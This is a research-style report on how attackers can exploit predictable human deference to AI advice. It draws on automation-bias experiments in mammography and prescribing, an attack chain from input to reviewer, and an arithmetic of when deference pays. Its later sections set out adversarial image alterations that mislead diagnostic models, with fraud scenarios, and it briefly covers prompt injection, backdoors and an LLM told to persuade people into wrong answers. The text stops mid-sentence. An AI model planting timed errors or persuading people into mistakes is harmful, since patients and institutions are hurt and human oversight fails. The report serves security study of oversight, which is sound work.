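# Predictable human deference as an attack surface in AI-aided decisions

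## What it means to attack a decision made by a person with AI advice

In many fields, an AI system produces an output and a person accepts or overrules it. Radiologists read scans that software has already marked up, bank staff review payments that a model has scored for fraud, and drivers supervise cars that steer themselves. The person is there partly as a safeguard. Institutions call this human oversight, a person's assigned duty and power to monitor an AI system and correct or stop it, and the law requires it in some settings. In practice, people accept most of a reliable system's output, often with good reason, which makes their behaviour predictable. An attacker who can make the system err therefore gains most in cases that nobody will check, or where a check would not reveal the error.

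An experiment on breast screening shows how a wrong output gets past a competent reviewer. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks, with help from what they believed was an AI product. The suggested grade was correct for the first ten mammograms, which served to make the system credible, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning. For 12 of the remaining 40, the suggestion was wrong, though the image was unaltered. Very experienced radiologists graded 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

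These figures compare wrong suggestions with right ones, not with unaided reading, so part of the gap is the help that correct suggestions gave. A tool that errs on 12 cases in 40 is also much worse than one a clinic would be likely to keep, but users may well be worse at catching a better tool's errors. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (2019), a paper on why people monitor machines too little, cites an experiment in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable. A system that errs once in a thousand cases gives its users almost no practice at disagreeing with it.

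### Planted errors, deference and automation bias

The experimenters did much of what an attacker would want to do, although nobody was attacking the radiologists. They let trust build up and then put mistakes into selected cases. A planted error is a wrong AI output that an adversary has caused on purpose. It takes effect through deference, which means accepting an AI output without forming one's own judgement of the case. Deference need not be a mistake, since a clerk who defers to 500 correct outputs loses nothing.

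Automation bias is the term for cases where the habit does harm. A person commits an error of commission by following wrong automated advice, or an error of omission by missing a problem because the automation did not flag it. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) quotes an older definition, in which automated cues become "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Its experiment measured both kinds of error against an unaided baseline, which the mammography study lacked.

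In one experiment, 120 medical students in the last two years of their degree prescribed for nine invented patients. Each patient's list contained one drug that was clearly dangerous in that case. Without any alerts, students missed it in 49.1% of scenarios. Working alerts reduced this to 8.3%, which explains why hospitals buy such software. In a third condition, the software gave no warning about the dangerous drug, and students missed it in 77.8% of scenarios. The same faulty version raised a false alarm against a safe drug, which students then left out in 64.3% of scenarios, against a comparable error rate of 7.4% without alerts. The researchers had told the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always double-check, and the prescribing screens included a standard drug reference. Practising doctors with real patients might do better, but the explicit instruction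 to verify did not prevent the students' errors.

### The chain from input to action

Five links connect the facts of a case to the final decision: the input, the model, the display, the reviewer and the action. An attacker can interfere at any of them. In security, a system's attack surface is the set of points where someone could try to enter or exploit it. In *Secure human oversight of AI*, a paper led from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025) argue that human oversight adds to that surface. Their data-flow diagram includes the overseer as a component that receives data from the AI system, its users, the overseer's superiors and the software that supports oversight.

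The input may be a scan, a photograph of a road sign, a satellite signal or a job application. The best-known method of attacking it is the adversarial example, an input altered so that a model misjudges it, often with a change people do not notice. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classes this as an evasion attack, in which the attacker modifies the input to a finished model but not the model itself. Attackers use other methods for other kinds of input. Spoofing sends false signals that a receiver accepts as real. Prompt injection places text in material that a language model reads, so that the model treats the text as an instruction.

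Attacks on the model itself mostly happen during training. An attacker can tamper with the training data or the model's parameters to leave a backdoor, a hidden flaw to exploit once the model is in use. The model can otherwise perform normally, so a reviewer could have months of good experience with it and still have no evidence of the flaw.

The reviewer usually sees the model only through a score, a highlighted region or a paragraph of explanation, all of which an attacker can manipulate. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), an analysis of security in AI agents, points out that an attacker who shapes what people see, and when, can influence the outcome without defeating any technical control. A fluent explanation may lead a reviewer to overlook missing evidence.

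An attacker can also target the reviewer. The same analysis describes approval fatigue in workflows where AI agents generate many small changes and a person must sign off on each one. Ditz and colleagues add bribery, coercion and the theft of an overseer's login. These three methods require access to a particular person or account, and seeking it risks discovery. A planted error requires no such access, and even an honest, well-rested reviewer can confirm it.

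The last link is the action, where a correction counts only if it arrives in time. Ditz and colleagues note that flooding the overseers' network with traffic could stop them from intervening at all. They adopt four conditions for effective oversight from earlier work: sufficient knowledge of the system ("epistemic access"), the power to intervene, control over one's own actions, and the right intentions. A planted error can remove the overseer's epistemic access while leaving the other three conditions intact.

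Tampering early in the chain tends to affect later steps. In Ditz and colleagues' diagram, the software that advises the overseer uses the AI system's own operating data. If those data reflect a manipulated input, the advice may repeat the system's error while appearing to be an independent second opinion.

To identify which links are in danger in a given case, analysts write a threat model, which states what an attacker wants, knows and can change. NIST classifies attacks by these features and by the stage at which they occur. The attacker's goal may be to make a system unavailable, extract private information, or make the system produce outputs that suit the attacker, which includes planting errors. When a person reviews the decision, the threat model has to cover more than the AI model. An attacker who wants a tumour to go unreported may be able to alter the image file but not the patient's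 earlier scans, and may know that the clinic's readers spend little time on unflagged images. Both facts affect whether the attack will work, but testing the AI model alone would not reveal them.

The earlier scans in that example are independent evidence, meaning information about the case that the attack has not affected. What qualifies depends on the attack. An image altered to mislead the model is still independent evidence for a radiologist who looks at it if the alteration leaves the anatomy as it was, but not if it adds a fake tumour. An explanation generated by the deceived model is unlikely to qualify in either case.

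An American lawsuit shows how such evidence can expose an AI system's error, although the case involved an ordinary error rather than an attack. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a detective in Florence, Kentucky, is accused of relying solely on a face-recognition match to identify a suspect in a check fraud. Police arrested and jailed the wrong man. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank when someone presented the check. This evidence could contradict the match because it did not depend on the face-recognition system. In November 2026 a federal judge allowed the suit to proceed, holding that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

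### Why a planted error differs from a random one

Suppose a model is right in 99 cases out of 100. Over 10,000 cases it makes about 100 errors, in whatever kinds of cases it handles badly. Some errors are harmless, some are so odd that anyone would notice, and others come with a blurred image or a low confidence score that gives the reviewer a reason to check. A reviewer who accepts everything is wrong about 1% of the time, and an organisation can decide whether that is tolerable.

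An attacker chooses the case rather than drawing from this pool, so a single error can fall on the one payment or patient that matters. The 99% is then a poor guide, because it measures performance on inputs that nobody had tampered with. The attacker can also pick a case that looks routine, where a reviewer has no reason to pause.

The attacker also chooses which way the advice is wrong, and reviewers do not resist both kinds of error equally. A mammography study, published in *Radiology* in July 2026 and described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, tested readers with real mistakes made by a commercial AI tool. Where the tool had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 39%, against 71% when they read without AI. Where it had flagged healthy tissue, their rate of correctly clearing the case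 rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. On this evidence, it is easier to get a cancer overlooked than to get a false alarm believed. This may not hold for other groups, since the prescribing students readily accepted false alarms, but an attacker only needs to know which kind of error a particular group of reviewers tends to accept.

The attacker can often also choose when the error appears, such as after a long run of correct outputs or during a rush, while ordinary errors coincide with these conditions only by accident.

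### A formula for the chance that an attack takes effect

It helps to keep the model's weakness apart from the reviewer's. The formula below is this report's own simplification, meant for bookkeeping:

chance that an attack takes effect = s(1 − v·d)

Here s is the chance that the manipulation fools the model. The look rate, v, is the share of planted errors for which the reviewer examines evidence other than the AI output. The catch rate, d, is the share of those examinations in which the reviewer recognises the error and acts in time. A planted error survives if the reviewer does not look, with probability 1 − v, or looks but does not catch it, with probability v(1 − d). The total probability that it survives is therefore 1 − v·d.

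The numbers in the table are invented for illustration.

| Situation | s | v | d | Attack takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional checking, sound evidence | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.51 |
| Full checking, sound evidence | 0.7 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.07 |
| Full checking, forged evidence | 0.7 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.49 |

The first and third results are almost equal but have opposite causes. With occasional checking, 0.49 of the 0.51 comes from cases in which nobody checked, so checking more often would remove most of the risk. With forged evidence, everybody checked, so only better evidence (a higher d) or a more robust model (a lower s) would help. An organisation that only counted successful attacks could not distinguish the two cases. More generally, raising v lowers the attacker's chance of success by s·d times the increase, so each ten-point rise lowers it by about six points when d is 0.9 and by about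 two when d is 0.3.

Some experiments support separating v from d. Lyell and colleagues cite studies in which people followed wrong advice even though they had viewed all the information they needed to refute it, an effect known as "looking but not seeing". The 2026 mammography study is less clear, because eye tracking recorded slightly less looking. When the tool had missed the cancer, readers fixated on points in the image 0.44 times a second, against 0.47 unaided, and for 0.54 seconds at a time, against 0.56. These changes are small beside the 32-point fall in sensitivity, but the study had only ten readers, and the fixation rate does not show whether they looked at the tumour. Inexperience is an unlikely explanation for the fall, since the readers had a median of 14 years' experience, according to *Automation bias in action*, a conference abstract by the same team (Taib, Partridge and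 colleagues).

Look rates from everyday work are harder to find. Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, surveyed staff at a Romanian hospital, 56 of whom regularly used generative AI to draft clinical documents. These users said they verified 70% of the drafts line by line on average, and those who trusted the tools more reported verifying fewer. But 0.7 would be a poor value for v, because people may overstate their diligence, and reading a draft closely is not the same as comparing it with the patient's record. An attacker would also aim for the 30% of drafts that users don't verify line by line.

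The formula treats s, v and d as separate averages, but a single manipulation can change several of them at once. For example, an input that produces a confident wrong answer may raise s and lower v. The formula also leaves out the drawbacks of checking, which takes time and can lead a suspicious reviewer to overrule correct outputs.

### How little research covers the human side

Research on adversarial examples has concentrated on models. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, searched security researcher Nicholas Carlini's list of 9,275 papers on the subject from 2021 to 2025 and found nine that dealt meaningfully with human factors.

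The true number is probably higher. A filter of 15 keywords, such as "trust" and "perception", first cut the list to 5,719 papers. Software then compared each abstract with short descriptions of six human-related themes, using a fixed similarity threshold, and a manual check followed. These steps could have excluded a paper that reported an experiment with people but barely mentioned it in the abstract. The list also covers only preprints from one repository, so it may lack studies that appeared only in medical or psychological journals. Even if the search missed nine relevant papers for every one it found, the share would be only about 1%.

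*When AI Persuades* (2026), a study of misleading AI explanations, reports that most research on attacks still focuses on the model, while a smaller but growing body of work examines how attacks affect human decisions. In 2025, Ditz and colleagues found no systematic security analysis of human oversight. For most applications, s is therefore the best-measured term, while estimates of v and d come largely from experiments on errors that no attacker had chosen.

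## Why relying on an accurate model is reasonable and still exploitable

Reviewers who rarely check a good model's output are often making the best use of it. Suppose a decision is a simple yes or no, a model is right in 95% of cases, a reviewer working alone is right in 85%, and their errors are independent. The model is then right and the reviewer wrong in 14.25% of cases (0.95 × 0.15), while the reverse happens in 4.25% (0.05 × 0.85). They disagree in 18.5% of cases, and the model is right in 77% of those.

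A reviewer who knows only these figures about the case should therefore give way at every disagreement. But this leads to the same decisions as never forming a view, so the reviewer might as well save the effort. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* reports a similar assumption in engineers' models of how people supervise machines, which is that people attend to information according to its expected value and the effort of getting it. As the AI model improves, a look is less likely to turn anything up, so the look rate (v) should fall.

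In practice, reviewers do know something else about the case. In *Who Should I Trust*, Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023) argue that whether to accept the AI's output should depend on who is more likely to be right about that case. A low-confidence output may still be worth accepting if the reviewer is even more likely to be wrong. In their experiment, 293 people predicted from demographic and job data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The software used similar cases to estimate how likely each participant was to be right, then compared that estimate with the AI's. Participants who received this comparison, in any of three forms, trusted the AI more appropriately than those who saw only its confidence, especially when its recommendation was wrong.

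This kind of selective deference is better than blanket deference, but both depend on how well the model and the person perform on ordinary cases. If the model makes a planted error with high confidence, on a kind of case it usually gets right, comparing the model with the person will still favour the model.

### What planted errors do to the arithmetic

Now suppose planted errors make up 1% of 10,000 cases. The model is wrong in all 100, but the reviewer is still right 85% of the time because the attack doesn't change the evidence. A reviewer who always defers to the model decides 9,405 cases correctly (95% of the other 9,900) but stops none of the planted errors. A reviewer who always uses their own judgement decides 8,500 correctly, including 85 of the 100 with planted errors.

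If every decision counts equally, deference still comes out ahead by 905 decisions. Its lead shrinks as attacks become more common and disappears when the share of cases attacked, a, reaches about 10.5%, the point where 0.95(1 − a) = 0.85.

A plain count treats all errors alike, though, and an attacker picks cases for what they are worth. Switching from deference to one's own judgement means getting 990 more ordinary cases wrong (9,405 − 8,415) in return for stopping 85 planted errors. At the 1% rate, the switch pays only if a planted error costs more than about 11.6 ordinary ones (990/85). With m for the model's accuracy on ordinary cases and h for the reviewer's accuracy, the general condition is

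cost of a planted error ÷ cost of an ordinary error > (1 − a)(m − h) ÷ (a·h)

The rarer attacks are, the more harm a planted error must do before people are better off relying on their own judgement instead of the model's. If one case in 1,000 is attacked, a planted error must do as much harm as about 118 ordinary errors, and if one in 10,000 is attacked, as much as about 1,176. An organisation can therefore be right to defer to the model and still be reliably exploitable by anyone who attacks rarely enough.

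A disagreement also gives the reviewer little warning of an attack. At the 1% attack rate there are about 1,917 disagreements, of which 85 come from planted errors. The model is still right in 74% of all disagreements, compared with 77% without an attack, so a reviewer who notices a disagreement is still more likely to be right by deferring.

The example's most important assumption is that the evidence is intact. If the attacker forges it as well, and the reviewer is right in only 30% of the attacked cases, the reviewer's own judgement stops 30 planted errors and the break-even point rises to 33 ordinary errors per planted error. If the forgery is perfect, checking stops no planted errors, so the switch isn't justified however harmful they are. The example also assumes that every attack fools the model, that the reviewer is no less accurate after hours of uneventful work, and that the attack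 rate is fixed. But attackers may well attack more often once they learn that nobody checks, so if a rate measured while staff were checking is used to justify a policy of not checking, it could be too low.

### Why selective checking can beat both policies

Full deference and full reliance on one's own judgement both treat every case alike. The 10.5% threshold also applies to any group of cases, so a reviewer can use their own judgement where attacks are concentrated and defer elsewhere. Suppose the cases are payments, and 80 of the 100 planted errors are among the 500 largest. Judging those 500 unaided and deferring on the rest gives 9,431 correct decisions and stops 68 planted errors. This is better than full deference on both measures. It is also better than judging every case unaided, unless a planted error does more harm than about 56 ordinary ones.

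The result depends on which 500 cases the reviewer checks. If only 20 planted errors are among them, the reviewer stops 17 of those errors and the total drops to 9,374, which is lower than under full deference. Selecting the largest amounts helps because an attacker who avoids the checked group has to settle for less money. Selecting cases that look odd works less well against an attacker who can make a case look routine.

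Reviewers can also use disagreement to choose which cases to check. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested a procedure in which a person and an AI system judge each case separately and a second person decides when they differ. If the second person's judgments are independent and also right 85% of the time, the procedure yields about 9,623 correct decisions in the example and stops about 72 planted errors. But it requires one person to judge every case without help and another to settle about 1,900 of them.

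| Policy, with 100 planted errors in 10,000 cases | Correct decisions | Planted errors stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Always defer | 9,405 | 0 |
| Always use own judgement | 8,500 | 85 |
| Judge 500 cases holding 80 of the planted errors, defer on the rest | 9,431 | 68 |
| Second reviewer settles disagreements | 9,623 | 72 |

Real reviewers are less independent than this. In the data that Berger and colleagues analysed, the second person rejected the AI's answer in only 47% of the disagreements in which it was wrong, because people and models tend to fail on the same cases. Planted errors may be different, because an attack can make a model fail on a case that people find easy. A second reviewer might then do much better than 47%, provided the evidence is intact. The data contain no attacks, so they cannot be used to test this.

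### How often people accept wrong advice

The arithmetic compares fixed policies, but people accept some outputs and reject others. If they rejected mainly the wrong ones, deference would be much harder to exploit. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested this on 122 questions for which the AI system had low confidence. Participants adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was correct and 61% of the time when it was wrong, so they had only a limited ability to tell the two apart.

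Such figures are hard to call a failing, since a person who follows a usually reliable adviser will sometimes follow it into error. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) removed this justification by testing people with advice that was almost always wrong. Across five experiments, 3,132 people each answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. In the third experiment, with 812 participants, those without AI gave correct answers 28% of the time. Those who could ask the AI did so 10% of the time, yet their mean confidence was 75.9, compared with 29.6 for those without it.

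Financial incentives helped a little. When participants gained ten cents for a right answer and lost ten for a wrong one, they asked for advice on 4.93 of the six questions rather than 5.44. Their accuracy with AI rose to 17%, still well below the 33% accuracy of people who faced the same stakes without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues also describe experiments by Shaw and Nave (2026) in which people who consulted an AI that made errors became less accurate and more confident. Neither incentives nor time pressure eliminated this effect.

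The film experiments are an extreme case. Participants had little but memory to check the advice against, and they may have assumed that the tool was as good as others they had used. The stakes were also only ten cents, far lower than those of a loan or a criminal charge. The drop in declined answers is more relevant to human review. In the first experiment, participants declined to answer 36% of the time without AI and 6% with it. Declining is roughly equivalent to referring a case one cannot resolve to a colleague, which is one way a planted error can be found.

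An attacker is unlikely to use a system that is always wrong, because people would eventually stop using it. A system that gives a false answer after building a good record is closer to the real danger. The third of four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this. In it, 420 psychology students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, and an AI assistant then advised them on five of these. For each student, the assistant argued either for the correct answer on all of the first four or for the wrong one on all four. On the fifth, it argued against a correct answer in which students had, on average, 95% confidence. Only some students saw the correct answer after each question.

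Among students who conversed with the assistant and received this feedback, 67% gave up their correct answer when the assistant had been right four times, compared with 21% when it had been wrong four times. Without feedback, the shares were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Feedback thus protected students from an assistant with a bad record, but those who had correctly learned that their assistant was reliable were more easily persuaded by its one false answer. *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) also reports simulations and an experiment with 25 three-person teams, which indicate that adversaries can exploit trust earned by good performance.

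The 67% partly reflects the assistant's skill in conversation, because the experimenters had instructed the language model to persuade as effectively as it could. Other students saw only a one-line message naming the supposedly correct answer, which is closer to what a screening tool displays. When the advice had a good record and these students had received feedback, 25% of them switched to the wrong answer. Berger and colleagues found a similar rate in ten datasets covering more than 41,000 decisions, on tasks from diagnosing skin lesions to spotting false headlines. When wrong AI advice conflicted with people's own correct judgement, they gave up their judgement about 20% of the time.

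The gap between 20% and 61% probably depends largely on whether people have already reached their own answer. A reviewer who opens a case with the model's output already on the screen usually hasn't. How sure people feel also matters. In the second experiment by Jones and colleagues, which gave 128 students no feedback, the last question was one the student had felt unsure about. Students deferred to the assistant on that question about 90% of the time, regardless of its record or whether it was right.

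### What happens when failures are rare

The better a model is, the longer its users go without seeing it fail. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) gave the first experimental evidence of how this affects people. Forty participants flew a simulated aircraft for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to notice any that it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at a high or a low level, and alternated every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability detected substantially fewer of the routine's failures than those with alternating reliability.

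When monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, and reliability made no difference. The effect therefore came from competition for attention, at least in sessions of this length. Much paid review resembles the condition with competing tasks, since staff have queues to clear and other duties.

A related effect occurs without any automation. In visual search, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which researchers call the low-prevalence effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that making targets rarer can by itself raise the miss rate from 10% to between 30% and 40%. Extreme rarity appears to be worse. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players of a baggage-screening game found 92% of items that appeared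 more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

People may miss more targets because they become worse at telling a target from its surroundings (lower sensitivity) or because they demand more evidence before reporting one (a stricter criterion). Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large criterion shift of 1.80 standard deviations but no reliable change in sensitivity. The estimate may be too high, because smaller studies reported larger effects and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. But the direction of the shift was consistent, and professional searchers did not differ reliably from novices. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites separate evidence of the effect in trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers watching for hazards.

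A stricter criterion lowers the catch rate (d) because the reviewer examines the evidence but finds it insufficient to act on. Rarity also seems to lower the look rate. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people fixate on fewer objects in each image as targets become rarer.

Feedback makes the shift larger. In the pooled studies, people who learned after every trial whether they had been right adopted a stricter criterion than people who received no feedback. Caruso and colleagues suggest that when targets are rare, feedback usually confirms that there was nothing to find, which strengthens the expectation of finding nothing. Similarly, most of the feedback given to the students who learned to trust a reliable assistant confirmed that agreeing with it was safe. Immediate feedback is still the best way to discover that a tool is bad, but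 when a good tool is rarely attacked, people mainly learn from it that checking is unnecessary.

Adding more reviewers does not necessarily fix the problem, because rarity biases all of them in the same direction. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) combined several people's judgements of the same images. Pooling usually reduced errors, but a majority vote only helps when most voters are right. In one condition where targets made up 10% of the images, individuals missed more than half of them, and the pooled judgement missed even more.

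Applying these results to AI review is an extrapolation, because the participants were looking for weapons, tumours or shapes, whereas a reviewer is looking for mistakes in a model's output, which can take many forms. The frequencies are comparable, however, since a model that is right 95% of the time is wrong in 5% of cases, and most of the pooled experiments used targets that appeared between 2% and 5% of the time. If rarity made reviewers miss 40% of planted errors instead of 15%, a reviewer using their own judgement would stop 60 planted errors in the worked example instead of 85. If accuracy on ordinary cases stayed the same, a planted error would then have to be as harmful as 16.5 ordinary errors, up from 11.6, for own judgement to break even.

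### The reply that people already distrust AI too much

Many researchers worry about underreliance, the rejection of correct advice. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) argues that it can do as much harm as overreliance. Berger and colleagues have strong evidence that underreliance is common. When the AI was right and the person's first judgement was wrong, people adopted the AI's answer only 34% of the time.

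Their figures also show that this stubbornness led to more wrong decisions. The AI and the person were in conflict in 34% of all cases, with the AI right in 21% and wrong in 13%. Given how often people switched in each situation, they settled about 52% of these conflicts correctly, whereas always giving way would have settled about 62% correctly. More deference would therefore have improved decisions in an organisation that faces no attacks.

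Trust can also fall quickly once people see errors. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, where all 123 students received feedback, an assistant that was always wrong persuaded 56% of the students it disagreed with in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* describes how people tend to expect automation to be perfect, and so underestimate the reliability of a good but imperfect tool after seeing it fail. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which people thought a model was less accurate after it failed at something easy than after it failed at something hard.

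This reply is a good argument against the idea that people accept whatever a machine produces. Distrust also limits how often an attacker can use the same opening once the errors are discovered. It protects less against an attack that stays hidden, because someone has to discover the error first, and a successful planted error may leave an approved payment or a cleared scan that nobody reopens. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people supervising an AI coding agent, several participants said they checked later work more carefully after they noticed or learned of a failure. "That made me think there might be a trap in the questions," one explained. The effect appeared to be short-lived, and later work that seemed successful may have restored their trust.

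General distrust is also a poor substitute for detecting wrong outputs. A reviewer who overrules the model more often, without getting better at telling which outputs are wrong, falls somewhere between the two fixed policies in the worked example. Each increase in overruling stops a few more planted errors but gets many more ordinary cases wrong. An organisation that notices those ordinary mistakes and has never discovered an attack has good reason to ask its staff to defer more.

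## Medical images altered invisibly to mislead the diagnostic model

In medical imaging, an attacker can change a model's diagnosis by altering the image in ways a doctor would not see. A doctor who examines the image can still judge it independently of the model, so the attack works mainly on reviewers who accept the output without looking. It therefore depends heavily on a low look rate (v).

### How a small change misleads a classifier

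An image classifier turns pixel values into a probability for each possible diagnosis. During training, a computer adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss, a number that is large when the model gives the correct diagnosis a low probability. An attacker does the reverse, leaving the parameters alone and adjusting the image to make the loss as large as possible, within a limit on how far any pixel may move:

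maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x is the original image, y its correct diagnosis, θ the model's parameters, L the loss and δ the change to the image. The norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel, so the condition means no pixel may change by more than ε.

Ordinary digital images store brightness in whole steps from 0 (black) to 255 (white). An ε of 4/255 lets each pixel's brightness change by up to four steps, so a mid-grey pixel at 128 could end up between 124 and 132. An ε of 16/255 allows changes of up to about 6% of the full range. Changes this small look like faint grain at most, and they don't shift the outline of a lung or a mole.

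Pixel changes too small to see can still mislead a model because their effects add up. Suppose a very simple model multiplied each of 50,000 pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight of either 0.001 or −0.001 and summed the results. Moving every pixel by 0.02 in the direction that raises the sum would increase it by 1 (50,000 × 0.001 × 0.02), which could be enough to change a diagnosis. Random noise of the same size would typically shift the sum by only about 0.0045, because most of the changes would cancel out.

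According to *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018), real networks are more complicated, but researchers generally trace adversarial examples to components that behave in this linear way. The linear approximation holds only over short distances, so the paper's method took 20 small steps, recalculating the best direction after each one and trimming any change that exceeded ε.

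### The first medical demonstrations and the motive for fraud

Finlayson and colleagues built three classifiers, modelled on the leading medical systems of the time, to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, collapsed lungs in chest X-rays and melanoma in skin images. They set ε at 0.02, about five steps in 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. They judged the changes imperceptible themselves, without testing this with clinicians.

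| Images | Accuracy on unaltered images | Attack built on a substitute model | Attack built on the target model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | 91.0% | 0.01% | 0% |
| Chest X-ray | 94.9% | 15.1% | 0% |
| Skin | 87.6% | 37.9% | 0% |

The substitute had the same design as the target, so even the weaker attacker had to know that design. The team considered this realistic because most medical image models at the time were adapted from one of a few public networks. The models' average confidence under the substitute attack was 91% to 93%, close to the 90% to 96% on unaltered images. A reviewer who checked only low-confidence outputs would have had little reason to check these.

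The paper's account of who might gain remains more relevant than its classifiers, which are now old. The United States spent about $3.3 trillion on health care in 2016, and one estimate put the cost of medical fraud in 2011 as high as $272 billion. Finlayson and colleagues expected insurers to start requiring an algorithm's confirmation before paying for some procedures. A dermatologist who wanted to bill for needless surgery could then alter the images to get that confirmation. They cite a Florida dermatologist who received a 22-year prison sentence after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures.

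An invisible alteration to a patient's own image would pass a check that could catch a simpler fraud, such as submitting a photograph of someone else's melanoma. Medical images are often as distinctive as fingerprints, so an insurer could compare a new image with the patient's earlier ones. Insurers might also alter mildly positive retinal images so that fewer patients qualified for surgery, and a drug company could distort the tumour measurements in a clinical trial.

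The scenarios were hypothetical, but they complicate the usual picture of human review because the treating doctor is the attacker in the billing example. The person who might catch the error works for the insurer and would probably never see the patient.

### Attacks on more recent models

Researchers have since turned to vision-language models, which take an image and a question and write an answer. In *When Background Matters*, Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) used 1,000 medical images, including X-rays, brain scans and skin photographs. They developed their alterations on four openly available models, then tested them on six others, among them GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two specialised medical models. They changed only the background, outside the region a doctor would examine, and designed the changes to draw the model's attention there. In one example, a model that had reported a possible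 brain tumour described the altered scan as normal.

A language model acting as a clinical judge scored the resulting diagnoses. It rewarded subtle changes to key findings and penalised obvious ones, such as naming the wrong kind of scan. The scores below therefore do not measure the share of patients misdiagnosed.

| Largest change per pixel | Qwen2.5-VL (general) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (general) | MedVLM-R1 (medical) |
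|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 8/255 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| 16/255 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.39 |

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that models which reason before answering, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and MedVLM-R1, resist the attack better. They tested so few models that other differences between them could explain the gap. In a simpler test on 100 chest X-rays, one specialised medical model misclassified the altered images more than 90% of the time, although it might have misread some of them without the attack. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) also reports confident misdiagnoses of chest X-rays after imperceptible changes.

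Larger alterations can be visible. Many medical images are greyscale, which makes distortions stand out, and Ghosh and colleagues criticise earlier attacks for producing noticeable distortions. Three medical interns, supervised by a senior expert, gave the new attack an average of 3.5 for preserving image quality and an older one 1.5.

### What a clinician could notice

When invisible noise misleads the model, an expert may easily catch the error, because the output doesn't match what the image plainly shows. *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021) makes this point in its introduction. A radiologist who sees an obvious tumour on a scan labelled "normal" has the evidence needed to reject the label, so the catch rate (d) defined earlier should be high.

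The chance that a reviewer catches the error won't be high for every image. Finlayson and colleagues note that even specialist radiologists disagree on well-defined tasks, and that a fraudster could choose to alter only borderline cases. An expert reviewing a doubtful mole would see what the camera recorded but couldn't tell that an attacker had caused the model's answer. Seeing the image is also little use to someone who cannot interpret it, such as a patient who sends a photograph to a chatbot.

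No published experiment appears to have measured how often clinicians catch this kind of attack while working with the deceived model. Zhou and colleagues came closest. Their study included a diagnostic model and five radiologists, but the images had tumours forged or erased, and the radiologists judged only whether each image was real, without seeing AI advice. In the study by Ghosh and colleagues, interns rated the attacks but did not diagnose patients with a model's help.

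The best indirect evidence comes from experiments in which radiologists read unaltered images alongside wrong AI suggestions. No attack caused these errors; either the experimenters inserted them or an AI product made them by itself. A radiologist facing an attack would be in a similar position, with a sound image and wrong advice. But an attacker could cause a more blatant error than these experiments used, or choose a case where the error is harder to see.

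### How radiologists respond to wrong suggestions

In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, accuracy fell sharply at every level of experience, but least among the most experienced readers. That group had only five members, compared with 11 in each of the others, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Experience mattered most when the suggested grade was too high. In those cases, inexperienced readers scored 4.0 on the researchers' measure of bias, moderately experienced readers 2.4 and very experienced readers 1.2. Average reading time fell over the session for inexperienced and experienced readers. They may have been relying more on the suggestions or getting used to the software.

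A later experiment used smaller errors and separated two ways of showing the advice. Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, in *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, asked six breast radiologists to read 200 mammograms. They secretly moved 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category, enough to be wrong but still plausible. In some cases the recommendation appeared before the radiologist's own decision and in others after it. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* gives the results:

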